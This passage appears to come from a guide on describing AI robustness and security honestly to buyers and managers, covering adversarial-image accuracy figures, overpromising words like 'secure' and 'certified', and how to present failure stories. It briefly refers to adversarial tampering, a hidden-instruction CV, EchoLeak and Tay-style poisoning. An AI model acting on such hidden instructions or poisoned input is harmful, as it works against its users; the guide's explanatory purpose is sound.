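The supplier then has to specify the tampering. Here, a program shifts the colour values of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, choosing the shifts to fool the model. A chart of 100 squares could use 75 dark squares for images the model reads correctly with or without tampering, 19 pale squares for those it gets wrong only after tampering, and 6 white squares for those it gets wrong even without tampering.

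The new sentence is clearer, but it still leaves out a good deal:

- The 75 is an upper limit. A better attack might fool the model on more of the images.
- It covers small colour changes. The model may do worse if somebody rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object.
- An ordinary model reads 99 or 100 of the untouched images correctly, so the protection has a price.
- An attacker who can choose the image will choose one that works. The figure is therefore not the chance that a real attack fails.
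- The images show ten kinds of object. The result says little about passport photographs and nothing about card payments.

All this information won't fit in one sentence. For a buyer, the most important additions are probably the ordinary model's score and the warning that a better attack could lower the 75. The evidence that counts with a common denominator help readers comes from research on health and privacy risks. We can reasonably expect them to help with robustness too, but the supplier should still ask a few readers of the sentence what they think an attacker could do.

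### Words that promise too much

The word "secure" is vague because it doesn't specify an attacker or a condition that must stay true. Instead of "our assistant is secure", a bank could say "a customer can't use our assistant to see another customer's transactions", which someone can test. "Certified" can also mislead people, because it sounds as if an inspector had approved the answer, but a certified answer can still be wrong.

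Cullen and colleagues had no user study to back their warning about "certified", but the second survey by Cummings and colleagues gives it some indirect support. One of the survey's six descriptions called differential privacy "the gold standard" without explaining how it works, and this nearly doubled the odds that respondents thought hackers couldn't get their data. A description that mentioned Apple and Uber as users of the technique had almost the same effect. People apparently infer specific protections from general praise and famous names.

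Readers can also take "tested" to mean more than it does, particularly if they treat a passed test as a guarantee, as some of the developers in Dhanorkar's study did. The word is uninformative unless the supplier can say whom the system was tested against, what it was tested for, and how many times it failed, so a buyer can ask for those details.

### Using a failure story

Describing a real failure can help a manager see why a property matters, but it can also give the impression that such failures are normal. The simplest way to avoid this is to say what share of users was affected. For example, "In March 2023, a software bug may have exposed partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window" is better than "ChatGPT leaked its users' card details", which sounds like a description of how the product usually behaves.

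Often nobody has counted such failures, and the speaker should then say that their frequency is unknown. The speaker should also say whether anyone was harmed. EchoLeak, for example, has no known victim, and leaving that out makes a demonstration sound like a crime. An invented example, such as the CV with the hidden line, can explain how an attack works without implying anything about how common it is, as long as the audience knows the example is invented.

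The failure in the story should also have a cause that could affect the system under discussion. Tay is a good warning for a bank that plans to retrain its fraud classifier on whatever customers confirm, because strangers could influence both systems by using them. Tay is much less relevant to a chatbot that never learns from its users, however memorable Tay's messages were.
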